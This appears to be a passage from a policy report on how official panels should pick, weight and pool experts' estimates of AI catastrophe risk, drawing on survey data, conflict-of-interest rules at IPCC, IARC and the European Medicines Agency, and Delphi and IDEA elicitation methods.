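When experts A and B are nearly equally accurate, perfect weights would barely improve on equal weights, and estimation errors cause a loss larger than that gain. The estimated weight on A, the more accurate expert, beats equal weighting only if it falls between 0.5 and 0.68, which happens about 44% of the time. When B's errors are twice as large as A's, equal weights do worse than using A's answer alone, and weights estimated from even a ten-question test do much better. Estimated and equal weights perform equally well when B's errors are about a third larger than A's.

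The case for equal weights depends on how much the experts differ. Cooke's panels suggest that they often differ a lot, at least in calibration. But an organiser with twenty experts has to estimate nineteen weights from the same few questions, which adds noise.

The wider research on forecasting is also split. The review *Forecast combinations* describes half a century of increasingly elaborate schemes, with weights that change over time or allow for correlations. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, recommends starting with equal weights and changing them only with good knowledge of the subject or of which method is most accurate. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. But they were combining forecasting methods, which, unlike people who estimate AI risk, can build up long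 records on similar data. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013), a theoretical paper, identifies a wide set of conditions in which unequal weights do better even though the group recognises expertise imperfectly.

Averaging only removes errors that experts don't share. If $n$ experts each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

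$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If five experts each have a typical error of 10, their equal-weight average has a typical error of 4.5 when the errors are independent and 7.7 when the correlation between them is 0.5. At that correlation, the average of a thousand experts would still have a typical error of 7.1. AI researchers read mostly the same papers, so their errors are probably far from independent, and inviting more of them won't help much after the first few.

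### Does the screen pick better experts?

A screen is a weighting rule, since everyone who fails it gets zero weight. An organiser who can't measure expertise well enough to weight people differently has to explain how they can measure it well enough to exclude some of them. Defenders can answer that a screen only has to roughly separate people who know the subject from people who don't. The common tests are job, experience, publications, citations, nomination by peers, and self-rating. Saeri and colleagues, for example, accepted either experience or research contributions for their Delphi study.

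Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, checked whether several of these tests predicted accuracy. They ran six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, plant and animal health, and ecology. Participants introduced themselves, then privately rated how well each person present, including themselves, would answer factual questions in their field. They then answered five to ten such questions, discussed the results and answered again. The table gives the range of correlations across the six workshops. In the last two rows, a positive number means that higher-rated people were more accurate.

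| Peers' ratings compared with | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Years of experience | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Number of publications | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| Qualifications | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy before discussion | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy after discussion | −0.12 | 0.47 |

Participants largely agreed about who the experts were, even in workshops where most of them had just met and had heard only one-minute introductions. Their ratings followed experience closely, but none of the correlations with accuracy was statistically significant.

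A weak link between reputation and accuracy would be easy to miss in workshops of 13 to 25 participants, so reputation may still have some value. Averaged over the six workshops, the correlation is about 0.2, with higher-rated people tending to be more accurate. That would explain only about 4% of the differences in accuracy, which is too little to choose a panel by.

Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average was usually at least as good as the most highly regarded person's answer. However, they compared the group's average after discussion with the individual's answer before it, so some of the difference is due to the discussion. They conclude that organisers can only identify accurate people by testing them, which supports Cooke's position more than Bolger and Rowe's. Their participants did not mind being tested very much, and only one of 124 refused to let the organisers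 use their estimates.

DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, tested whether academics with higher rank or more citations make more accurate forecasts. They measured how hard nearly 10,000 online workers tried at a simple task under 18 conditions, such as extra pay or comparison with peers. They gave 208 academics the results of three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations were less accurate than those with fewer, although the academics had expected the highly cited among them to do best. Having published on the topic made no difference, and PhD students did at least as well as the academics.

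An account of the study in *SSC Journal Club*, a series of blog posts, gives the average errors, in points of the workers' score:

| | One person | Average of five people | Average of twenty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic experts | 169 | 114 | 99 |
| Undergraduates | 187 | 115 | 95 |

Individual online workers had an average error of 271, so a rough screen helped. But five undergraduates together easily beat one professor, and adding people improved accuracy more than raising the standard for inclusion. Across all 15 conditions, the experts' average beat 96% of the experts. In some conditions, though, most individuals beat the average, presumably because they erred in the same direction.

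DellaVigna and Pope also found that accuracy on one condition predicted accuracy on the others, much more strongly for non-experts than for academics. They could use these scores to pick undergraduates and PhD students who outperformed the academics, but scoring the academics brought a smaller improvement. This supports equal weights better than anything in the dispute between Cooke and his critics, because it suggests that once a screen has removed the people who know least, the remaining differences may be too small to be worth measuring. However, the evidence comes from a single online task, and Cooke's data on engineers and scientists show large differences between experts who had all passed some sort of screen.

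Neither study involved anything like an AI catastrophe. Rae and Alexander suggest that experts might forecast better than other people because they have private information, understand the causes, or are good at forecasting in general. All three advantages help least when there are few past cases and people understand the causes poorly. Rae and Alexander also describe a review of eight studies comparing experts' risk judgments with the public's. None of the eight measured accuracy, and the differences between experts and others could have come from age, gender or education.

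### Self-rated expertise as a multiplier

Some organisers ask experts how expert they are and use the answer as a weight. Shaffer and Voicu (2026) do this in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, which models how likely hackers are to break into an organisation's computers. Specialists estimate how well each security measure works and rate their own expertise in ordered categories. The model multiplies each specialist's influence by that rating.

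The paper itself describes this arithmetic as "not valid". The categories have an order, but the distances between them mean nothing, so a 4 doesn't represent twice as much expertise as a 2. Suppose a specialist who picks 2 thinks a firewall stops 40% of attacks, and one who picks 4 thinks it stops 90%. Weighting by these ratings gives a mean of 73%. If the survey had numbered the same categories from 0 instead of 1, the ratings would be 1 and 3, and the mean would be 78%. If each category counted double the one below it, the mean would be 80%. Equal weights give 65%.

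Shaffer and Voicu call the multiplier a practical compromise. They limit its effect by calculating weighted and unweighted means and medians and using the lowest of the four, so self-ratings can lower the final figure but not raise it.

Self-ratings may not help much in predicting accuracy. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, experts' self-ratings were close to their peers' ratings of them, which hardly predicted accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope found that confidence predicted accuracy among PhD students, MBA students and online workers, but they don't report the same for the academics, the sort of people an expert panel would invite.

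### Who counts as an AI expert?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, uses a publication screen in the largest series of surveys on AI risk. It surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 results are the latest available, since AI Impacts' methods *FAQ* still listed the 2024 results as "coming soon".

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered each person $50 and received 2,778 responses (15%). This screen admits a student who co-wrote one paper but excludes a specialist in AI policy and an engineer at an AI company who doesn't publish.

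The survey asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%. In 2022 the median was also 5%, but the mean was 14%.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. The same survey, which produced the mean of 16.2% mentioned earlier, asked one random group for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and their median was 5%. Another random group estimated the chance that this would happen *because humans could not control AI*, and their median was 10%, even though the first question already covers that case, so it can't be more likely. Grace and colleagues warn that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts,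 and that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

A stricter screen would change the answer only slightly, but in a way that a headline writer might notice:

| Respondents counted | Share who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| At least 10 years in their field | 51.4% |
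| At least 20 years in their field | 48.0% |

If a government admitted only people with 20 years in their field, the median estimate would drop below 5%, and the government could no longer say that most experts see at least a 5% chance of disaster. On the questions about extinction, university and industry researchers both had a median of 5%. The median was 10% for those who took their first degree in Asia and 5% for those who took it in North America and Europe.

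People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues are inconsistent about the size of this gap for "extremely bad" outcomes. In one of their tables, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such outcomes more than 10%, so the group's median should be above 10%, but another table lists it as 5%.

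Entirely different screens give a wider spread. Grace and colleagues collect these medians from other studies:

| Group | Year asked | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at two leading AI conferences | 2019 | 2% |
| AI specialists in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | 3% |
| Nuclear and biological risk specialists in the tournament | 2022 | 2% |
| General existential-risk specialists in the tournament | 2022 | 4.75% |
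| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.38% |

The tournament asked about human extinction by 2100, and the 2019 survey used the broader "extremely bad" category, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The groups of specialists were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI specialists' median runs from about 0.5% to 10%. Even so, a government that defined its experts as people who study existential risk would get a figure about twelve times as high as one that chose superforecasters.

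### Who answers, and who joins the field

Because 85% of the people contacted for the 2023 survey did not respond, the researchers who worry most could have been overrepresented. AI Impacts tried to prevent this with an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Almost everyone who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and found that women, people in industry and highly cited authors were less likely to take part.

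The strongest evidence against a large selection bias comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of alarm, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them were AI safety researchers with high estimates, AI Impacts' figures imply that removing them would leave the median at about 5%.

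The mean is more sensitive to a small group with extreme answers. If that tenth of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes an average probability of 40%, removing them would lower the mean from 9% to about 5.4%. A body that worries about self-selection therefore has a good reason to prefer the median.

In a debate about *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post on the results, one participant pointed out that the largest measured differences in response rates between groups of researchers were about 1.5 to 1. If concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as unconcerned ones, an observed 40% who are concerned would mean a true share of about 31%. If unconcerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond, the true share would be 50%. The first correction would lower the 57.8% who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance to about 48%. So a fairly modest bias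 could push the median below 5%, though not far enough to show that AI researchers think the risk is negligible.

Some doubters also exclude themselves by declining to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, knows of a few researchers who declined because of their opinions. In a poll of twelve people who had refused, two said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such surveys, such as campaigns to slow AI down. The poll suggests that such opinions could account for something like 10% of refusals, though Grace thinks this unlikely. Even if they did, and all of those people would have given "extremely bad" outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share giving at least 5% would drop only from 57.8% to about 53%, assuming that everyone else who refused resembled the respondents.

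Self-selection also happens much earlier, when people choose what to work on. Critics argue that AI safety researchers joined the field because they already thought the risk was high, so their high estimates reflect what they believed at the start rather than what they have learned. Others reply that people who doubt the risk stay out of the field, so researchers outside it are not a neutral sample either.

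Suppose 200 of 1,000 young researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 800 put it at 2%, for a mean of 7.6%. A quarter of the worried researchers and 1% of the unworried ones go into AI safety. The 58 safety researchers then have a mean of 26%, and the 942 others have a mean of 6.5%, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. A panel of only safety researchers would greatly overstate the whole group's mean, and a panel that barred them would slightly understate it.

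Real safety researchers may have learned something from their work. Grace and colleagues say that thinking more about a subject presumably improves predictions about it, but that people may also think about it more because they are worried, and their data can't separate these two effects. Separating them would require asking the same people for estimates before they entered the field and again some years later.

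## Excluding or recusing people with a stake

An expert who passes screening and scores well on test questions can still have a reason to want a particular answer. Supporters of conflict-of-interest rules think that someone who gains from one answer should not help decide the question, however skilled they are, because people outside the panel can't check how the stake affected their judgment.

Suppose an expert who works for an AI company puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%. Someone with the same knowledge and no ties to the company might also say 0.1%, or might say 2%. The employee may not know how much the job affects the estimate, and a reader of the panel's report can't find out. So the usual rules don't depend on whether a particular person is biased. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, says in its conflict-of-interest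 policy (IPCC 2024) that it isn't judging anyone's character or ability to stay objective. The policy is meant to avoid situations in which a reasonable person might dismiss the IPCC's work just because a conflict exists.

How much one slanted answer distorts the result depends on the pooling rule. The mean of the five estimates is 15.2%. If the employee would have said 2% without the job, the mean would be 15.6%. If the campaigner who says 50% would have said 20% without a cause to defend, it would be 9.2%. The employee matters more with the geometric mean of odds. Changing the employee's answer to 2% would raise that aggregate from 4.0% to 7.2%, while changing the campaigner's to 20% would lower it only to 3.1%. The median is 5% in every case, so reporting the median gives a panel some protection against a single slanted answer. It gives much less protection against several people who lean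 the same way, and none if the members write their conclusions together.

### What counts as a stake in AI

Salaries and shares are the most obvious stakes. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. If an employee holds 10,000 shares worth $100 each, a 10% rise in the price gains them $100,000 on paper.

An official risk assessment could affect the value of shares in AI companies. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Shareholders may gain from a low risk estimate, but they can also gain from a high one, which can make a company's product look powerful or justify safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Readers who don't know which way a stake might bias an estimate can't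 correct for it.

Research grants and computing credits are less visible. Academics who study large models need more computing power than most universities can buy, and AI companies give some of them access free or at a discount. The IPCC's disclosure form would cover this, since it includes equipment and facilities as well as money. Cogliano, Baan and colleagues (2004) explain in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* that consulting or research support can be as serious a conflict as a job or shares. When a company funds an expert's institution, they consider the amount, whether the institution depends on the money, and whether it pays for the expert's own work. They also count expected future support.

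Outside the companies, much AI safety research relies on a few philanthropic donors who give because they think the risk is serious. If an official panel found the risk negligible, they might give less. The declaration that Cogliano and colleagues describe covered only ties to commercial entities, so it would not have revealed this stake. The IPCC's form is broader and covers any organisation with an interest in the subject.

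Government employees may have to defend a policy or work for a ministry that wants AI for its armed forces. The IPCC therefore tells its authors to avoid approving, on a government's behalf, text they helped write.

A public commitment to a view can be a stake even when no money is involved. Someone who has spent ten years publicly warning about AI, or dismissing those warnings as fantasy, would be embarrassed to change sides.

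### Six responses, from disclosure to exclusion

Organisers who learn of a stake can respond in milder or harsher ways. For the company employee on the five-person panel, the options look like this:

| Response | What happens to the employee | Weight in the aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure | Tells the organisers, who keep it confidential | One fifth |
| Public disclosure | Stays, and readers can see the stake | One fifth |
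| Balance | Stays, alongside someone who leans the other way | One fifth, or one sixth if the organisers add a member |
| Recusal | Stays on the panel but sits out this question | Zero for this question |
| Witness | Answers the others' questions but has no vote | Zero |
| Full exclusion | Takes no part | Zero |

The first three leave the employee's answer in the aggregate. With public disclosure, readers see "0.1%, employed by an AI company" and have to guess how much to discount the estimate. Tucker and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is not enough for the UN's AI panel, and ask for a standing committee with rules on recusal and attention to balance.

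### The cancer agency's invited specialists

The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer convenes working groups to judge how strongly the evidence shows that something causes cancer. Companies sponsor many of the studies, so some of the best-informed scientists have taken money from interested parties. According to Cogliano and colleagues, the agency created the role of invited specialist so that it could have both the best-qualified experts and evaluations whose impartiality was beyond question.

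The current preamble to IARC's evaluations (IARC 2019) defines an invited specialist as someone with critical knowledge and a serious conflict of interest. Invited specialists may join the discussions and help write the section on how people are exposed to the substance, but they may not chair a meeting, write about the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. A similar arrangement for AI might let a company engineer help write a chapter on how companies train and deploy models, but leave the risk rating to others.

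All participants in an IARC meeting declare their interests before they are invited. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes their names with a summary of what they declared, so that outsiders can report anything missing. Members are expected to avoid paid work related to the substance under review until the full evaluation is out.

The rules are meant to keep invited specialists from "developing or influencing" the evaluation. But the specialists can speak in discussions during a meeting that lasts about eight days, and if they change a colleague's mind, they have influenced the result.

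### Confidential forms at the climate panel

The IPCC has its climate report authors fill in a confidential conflict-of-interest form, and the scientists who lead the relevant working group decide whether there is a conflict. An author who has one can usually resolve it by selling the investment or staying out of the discussions it affects. In exceptional cases, the IPCC lets an author with an unresolved conflict continue if nobody else could make the same contribution. A committee must then publish the conflict and the reasons for the exception. The public doesn't see conflicts that are resolved in the usual way.

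The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy covers only current interests, so a pending job application is a conflict but the possibility of applying one day is not. The scientists who write the reports are volunteers. According to a proposal posted by the IPCC (2018), the group that designed the policy rejected the stricter rules that international organisations use for salaried staff, partly because those rules might discourage people from taking part.

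### The medicines agency's public register

The European Medicines Agency evaluates medicines for the European Union and publishes the CV and declaration of interests of every expert it uses. Under its policy in force since May 2025 (European Medicines Agency, 2024), anyone who currently works for a drug company, advises one on general matters or owns shares in one can't take part in the agency's work. Diversified funds that someone else manages don't count. Restrictions end as soon as an expert sells their shares, but last for three years after an expert leaves a company's staff. An expert whose university receives a grant from a company can still be a member, but can't chair discussions of that company's medicines.

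The European Medicines Agency's 2025 annual report on independence (2026) gives some idea of how the rules work in practice. At the end of 2025 the agency's register had 5,276 experts. When the stricter version of the rules took effect, four members of committees or other groups had interests that ruled them out, and all four gave up those interests to stay. Staff compared 934 new declarations with the experts' CVs and found errors in 46, including 15 that left out a recent job, consultancy or clinical trial. This check can't catch an interest that an expert leaves off both documents. Staff also investigated two experts who had not declared a disqualifying interest, and concluded that neither omission was deliberate or grossly negligent.

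### The tobacco treaty's Article 5.3

Article 5.3 of the WHO's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. In November 2008 the treaty's members adopted the *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which are reprinted in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013). They start from the principle that the industry's interests and public health are in "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict". Under the guidelines, governments should not let anyone who works for the industry, or for a body that furthers its interests, join a committee or advisory group on tobacco or public health policy. Officials should meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. The same rules apply to state-owned tobacco companies, and all companies still have to supply information.

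Governments have turned this into national law in various ways, collected in a handbook by GGTC (2025), a tobacco-control organisation. Fooks, Smith and colleagues note in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* that countries differ considerably in how fully they have carried out the treaty as a whole.

The tobacco model is a poor fit for a panel on AI risk. When governments wrote the guidelines, they already knew that tobacco kills, and the WHO's member states had cited findings that the industry had spent years trying to subvert health policy. A government asks a panel about AI because it doesn't yet know how dangerous AI is, so a membership rule that treats AI companies like tobacco companies assumes part of what the panel is supposed to find out.

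### The same experts under different rules

If AI companies took the place of drug companies and chemical makers, the other three sets of rules would probably work out like this:

| Expert | IPCC | IARC | European Medicines Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company employee with shares | Recusal, or a publicly explained exception | Invited specialist at most | Barred, but could testify |
| Professor whose university gets a company grant for their work | Declares it; the group's leaders decide | Depends on the size of the grant and the reliance on it | Member, but can't chair discussions of that company's products |
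| Researcher who left a company last year and sold all their shares | No conflict | No fixed waiting period | Kept away from that company's products for three years |
| Unpaid campaigner for a ban on advanced AI | No conflict, but organisers should balance the view | Must declare public statements, which may count | No specific restriction |

The professor and the former employee would mostly face restrictions that apply to one company's products. Such limits suit an agency that judges one medicine at a time. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on every company's products, so on that question recusal would either have no effect or exclude the person completely. It would work better on narrow questions, such as whether one company's safety tests are any good.

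### What only the companies know

The main objection to excluding company staff is that they know things nobody else does, because they work with models before release, see internal test results and hear about failures that never become public. A panel without them may assess outdated technology. IAP, a network of the world's science academies, warns that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and that those positions may bring a panel "much needed insights and expertise".

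The European federation of drug companies made a similar complaint, warning that a strict reading of the new medicines rules could worsen a shortage of experts as research becomes more specialised, according to Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts*. The federation represents the companies that the rules restrict, so it has a stake too, though it may still be right. Four members gave up their interests, which suggests that the agency lost few sitting members, but nobody has counted the specialists who never put themselves forward.

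Defenders of exclusion reply that a panel can use someone's knowledge without giving them a vote. The European Medicines Agency can call a conflicted specialist as an expert witness. A witness who testifies in person attends only the part of the meeting that the company also attends, and does not join the deliberations. *FAO/WHO Joint Expert Meeting on Microbiological Risk Assessment (JEMRA)*, an account of the expert meetings that assess germs in food, describes a similar practice, in which someone with a conflict can attend parts of a meeting as a "resource person".

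A witness with no vote can still change the result. Without the company employee, the mean of the other four estimates is 19%. If the employee testifies and persuades the expert who said 20% to say 10%, the mean falls to 16.5%. That may be a good thing if the testimony was true, but the witness also chooses which facts to mention. For written evidence, IARC addresses this problem by ignoring a company's unpublished studies unless the company makes them public in enough detail for the working group to check for selective reporting. Under the same rule, an AI panel would count an insider's claim that a model had failed to help with a cyberattack only if the panel could see the test and learn how many other tests the company had run. Companies would often refuse to share this information, because of trade secrets or because the details might help attackers.

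Excluding company staff from a panel doesn't remove company evidence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's first report warns about developers assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them when it describes what AI can do. A panel of professors who own no shares in AI companies may still get most of its facts from those companies. This makes exclusion less useful than it looks, but it also weakens the objection that exclusion loses insiders' knowledge, since much of that knowledge reaches the panel anyway.

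Former employees are a good source of inside knowledge such as a feel for how fast the next model will improve or which warnings managers tend to ignore. The choice between the climate panel's rule and the medicines agency's rule matters most for them. A three-year wait does little harm when someone worked on a drug that will be on the market for decades, but it is long enough to make much of a former AI employee's inside knowledge obsolete. Former employees who kept their shares still have a current stake under any of these rules.

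### Almost everyone has something to declare

A rule against all stakes would exclude nearly everyone who knows much about AI. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel's members for full declarations, and they disclose ties of their own. One of them sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation fund their work. Their publisher also discloses grants from the Omidyar Network, and a fund of that name supports the UN panel. These ties don't show that their criticism is wrong.

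Long lists of minor interests can also hide the important ones. The number of experts on the medicines register with indirect interests rose from 403 to 971 in a year. The European Medicines Agency attributes the rise mainly to a new duty to declare jobs at universities and hospitals. Those jobs rarely led to restrictions.

The usual approach is to set a threshold for which interests count. The IPCC asks only about interests that are significant and relevant. The European Medicines Agency distinguishes having interests from having a competing interest, because the activities that create interests also give people their expertise. *Managing experts' conflicts of interest in the EU Joint Clinical Assessment* describes a matrix for EU assessments of new treatments, in which the type and date of an interest determine whether the expert is excluded or gets a limited role. An AI panel could agree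 on similar rules before it knew who the candidates were, which would make it harder to bend them for a friend or against an opponent.

### Is a strong opinion a conflict of interest?

The IPCC distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, meaning a strongly held point of view. A person has a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. A sincere belief is not a conflict if the person does not stand to gain, and organisers should deal with it by choosing authors with different perspectives.

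IARC draws the line less sharply. Its declaration of interests covers public statements and positions. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) confirm in *The IARC Monographs* that the agency considers these when it looks for conflicts, though most conflicts are financial. A code of conduct for experts who advise IARC also asks them to disclose relevant biases on the declaration form and aloud to their fellow members.

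The best argument for the climate panel's approach is that evidence can give an expert a view but not a financial stake. Excluding people with strong views can exclude those who know the best evidence for them, and it favours people who have never thought hard enough about AI risk to form a view. Experts can also remove a financial conflict by selling their shares, which they can't do with an opinion.

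The argument for counting opinions as a stake is stronger for AI than for climate change, because there is less evidence and estimates therefore depend more on prior beliefs. Opinions can also be tied to income. The director of an AI safety charity may sincerely believe that the risk is high, but also depend on donors who believe the same. It isn't clear that the climate panel's test of direct and material gain would cover this.

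IARC has a partial solution for researchers who are attached to their own findings. Samet and colleagues call this attachment "careerism", think it is uncommon, and describe safeguards that stop short of exclusion. Someone unconnected with a study writes or reviews its summary, and an independent expert presents it for discussion. On an AI panel, someone other than the researcher who designed a test for deceptive behaviour would explain its results to the others. This limits experts' influence over how the panel interprets their own work, but it doesn't correct for a general tendency to be alarmed or calm about AI risk.

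### Rules aimed only at industry

A rule that applies only to company staff would raise the combined estimate whenever they give lower estimates than everyone else, as the employee on the five-person panel does. Critics worry that AI panels will adopt such rules because a company salary is the easiest stake to see. IARC (2018) judges conflicts the same way whether someone works for a company, a university or a campaign group.

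A neutrally worded rule about financial gain will still exclude many more company employees than campaigners. Its defenders can fairly reply that company employees have far more money at stake, and that organisers can balance the opinions of those who remain. IAP likewise thinks a panel may need a strong view on one side to offset a strong view on the other.

But somebody has to decide how many seats each side gets. Suppose worried experts say 30% and unworried ones say 2%. A panel with equal numbers of each has a mean of 16%, and one with three unworried experts for every worried one has a mean of 9%. A chair who has read the candidates' published work can predict this and, in effect, choose the answer. Cogliano and colleagues recommend including all scientific views but don't specify proportions. That may be enough for a panel that describes the range of opinion, but one that publishes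 a mean also has to settle the proportions, and none of these bodies offers a formula for that.

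## Letting experts revise their estimates together

An analyst can weight experts by their test scores, or a chair can decide how many seats each side gets. Advocates of structured group methods would instead let the experts themselves determine how much influence each view has. Each expert gives an estimate, sees the others' estimates and reasons, and can then revise. Those whose reasons don't hold up should revise the most, so their first estimates lose influence while they stay on the panel.

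Suppose the expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% can't answer the others' questions and moves 60% of the way towards their average of 6.5%, ending at about 24%. If nobody else moves, the panel's mean falls from 15.2% to 10.0%. An organiser would have got the same result by giving the 50% expert's first answer a weight of 8% and each of the others 23%. In general, if $a_{ij}$ is the share that expert $i$'s revised estimate gives to expert $j$'s first one, the weight of $j$'s first estimate in the final mean is

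$$w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

This is the average trust that the panel, including expert $j$, ends up placing in $j$'s first answer. Nobody has to write test questions or justify giving an expert zero weight. But the calculation is the same whatever the experts' reasons for changing their estimates. If the expert who first said 50% gave way because the other four were more senior, that first answer would still end up with a weight of 8%.

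### Delphi and IDEA, step by step

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation described the Delphi method in 1963, and *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, sets out the usual steps:

1. Each expert privately fills in a questionnaire.
2. A facilitator summarises the answers and sends the summary to everyone without names.
3. The experts answer again, and can revise their estimates or leave them alone.
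4. The facilitator repeats this until the experts agree or no longer want to change anything.

In some versions the facilitator also passes on the reasons behind extreme estimates. This matters because an expert who sees only numbers cannot tell why others disagree.

In the IDEA protocol, named for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", experts discuss their estimates but don't have to agree. According to a short summary in Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018), the organisers recruit a diverse group, whose members look into the questions and give private estimates. The members then see how their answers compare with the others', discuss them with a facilitator, and privately give a second and final estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula. In the older Sheffield method, a facilitator instead helps the group to agree on one set of probabilities.

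Under IDEA, experts also give four numbers for each quantity: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. If one expert expects between 10 and 40 ransomware attacks, with a best guess of 20 and 70% confidence, and another gives a range with 90% confidence, the analyst can widen the first range to about 7 to 46 so that both represent 90% confidence. Letting experts choose their own confidence level should reduce the common habit of giving ranges that are too narrow.

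The two procedures protect against group pressure in different ways:

| Problem | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|
| The first or most senior speaker influences everyone | Experts answer before seeing anyone else's view, and the feedback has no names | Experts answer before the discussion, and estimates ideally stay anonymous, but people can tell who is talking |
| One member talks too much | Nobody talks | The facilitator has to step in |
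| People feel they should fall in line | They revise in private, but may see the group's answer several times | They revise in private, once, and don't have to agree |
| People understand the question differently | Written comments may reveal it | They can sort it out in conversation |

The IDEA protocol has experts discuss their estimates to clarify the questions and improve their arguments, at some risk that they will defer to higher-status colleagues. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* lists uses in conservation, biosecurity, engineering and political forecasting.

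Neither procedure specifies how to pool the estimates. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) notes that IDEA studies most often pool them with Cooke's classical model, which can again give one expert all the weight. An organiser can instead take a plain average of the second estimates.

### Controlled tests of accuracy

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi in 1999 and 2001. Delphi panels were more accurate than the average answer of groups whose members never interacted in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would win at least 12 of the 14 studies that were not ties less than 1% of the time. Delphi also beat ordinary meetings in five studies and lost in one. Rowe and Wright recommended weighting the final estimates equally, and Rowe and Fergus Bolger later argued against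 Cooke's weights.

However, many of these experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, and Delphi's advantage over a plain average was modest. A government that already averages experts' independent answers would gain less from Delphi than one that relies on a committee meeting.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA with 76 people whose knowledge of Australia's Great Barrier Reef varied. The study randomly assigned them to eight groups and asked them remotely about 14 future events and conditions on the reef. Once the outcomes were known, the pooled group estimates had almost always beaten the individual ones. Feedback and discussion improved both individual and group estimates, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

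This is good evidence that a second round helps when people know different things and can look up relevant facts, but weaker evidence about why it helps. Hemming and colleagues compared the same people's first and second answers, so some people might have improved just by thinking about the question again. The answers to the reef questions were also known soon enough to score the estimates, which won't be true for an AI catastrophe.

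Discussion can be combined with performance weights. In a later paper, Hemming and co-authors show ecologists how to add Cooke's weights at the end of the IDEA protocol. These weights depend on test questions, though, which add work for the experts, and organisers often choose IDEA or Delphi because they can't find good test questions.

### When agreement is only conformity

The main objection to these methods is that people's estimates may converge without becoming more accurate. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students to answer the same factual questions five times. The answers of students who saw one another's responses converged, but their average became no more accurate, and the students grew more confident.

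Defenders of Delphi can answer that Lorenz's students exchanged only numbers and had no arguments to learn from. Exchanging only numbers doesn't always make a group's estimate worse, though. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) reanalyses four experiments, including Lorenz's. People exchanged only numbers in three of them and chatted online in the other. The paper proposes that the result depends on where most members start. A drift towards the majority improves the group's average if most members start on the same side of that average as the truth, and worsens it if most start on the other side. In the reanalysed experiments, the majority was on the truth's side in 63% of trials and on the wrong side in 29%, and the rest were evenly split. In a replication the figures were nearly equal, at 49.5% and 46.5%.

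On the panel of five, the mean is 15.2%, and three of the experts gave lower estimates. If the others drifted towards this majority, the mean would fall. Nobody on the panel can know whether that would make it more accurate, since it would if the true chance of catastrophe were 5% but not if it were 20%.

Even the choice of feedback can steer the result. Suppose all five experts move halfway towards whatever figure the facilitator shows them, without hearing any arguments:

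| Figure shown to the panel | Mean after revision | Median after revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 5% |
| The median, 5% | 10.1% | 5% |
| The mean, 15.2% | 15.2% | 10.1% |

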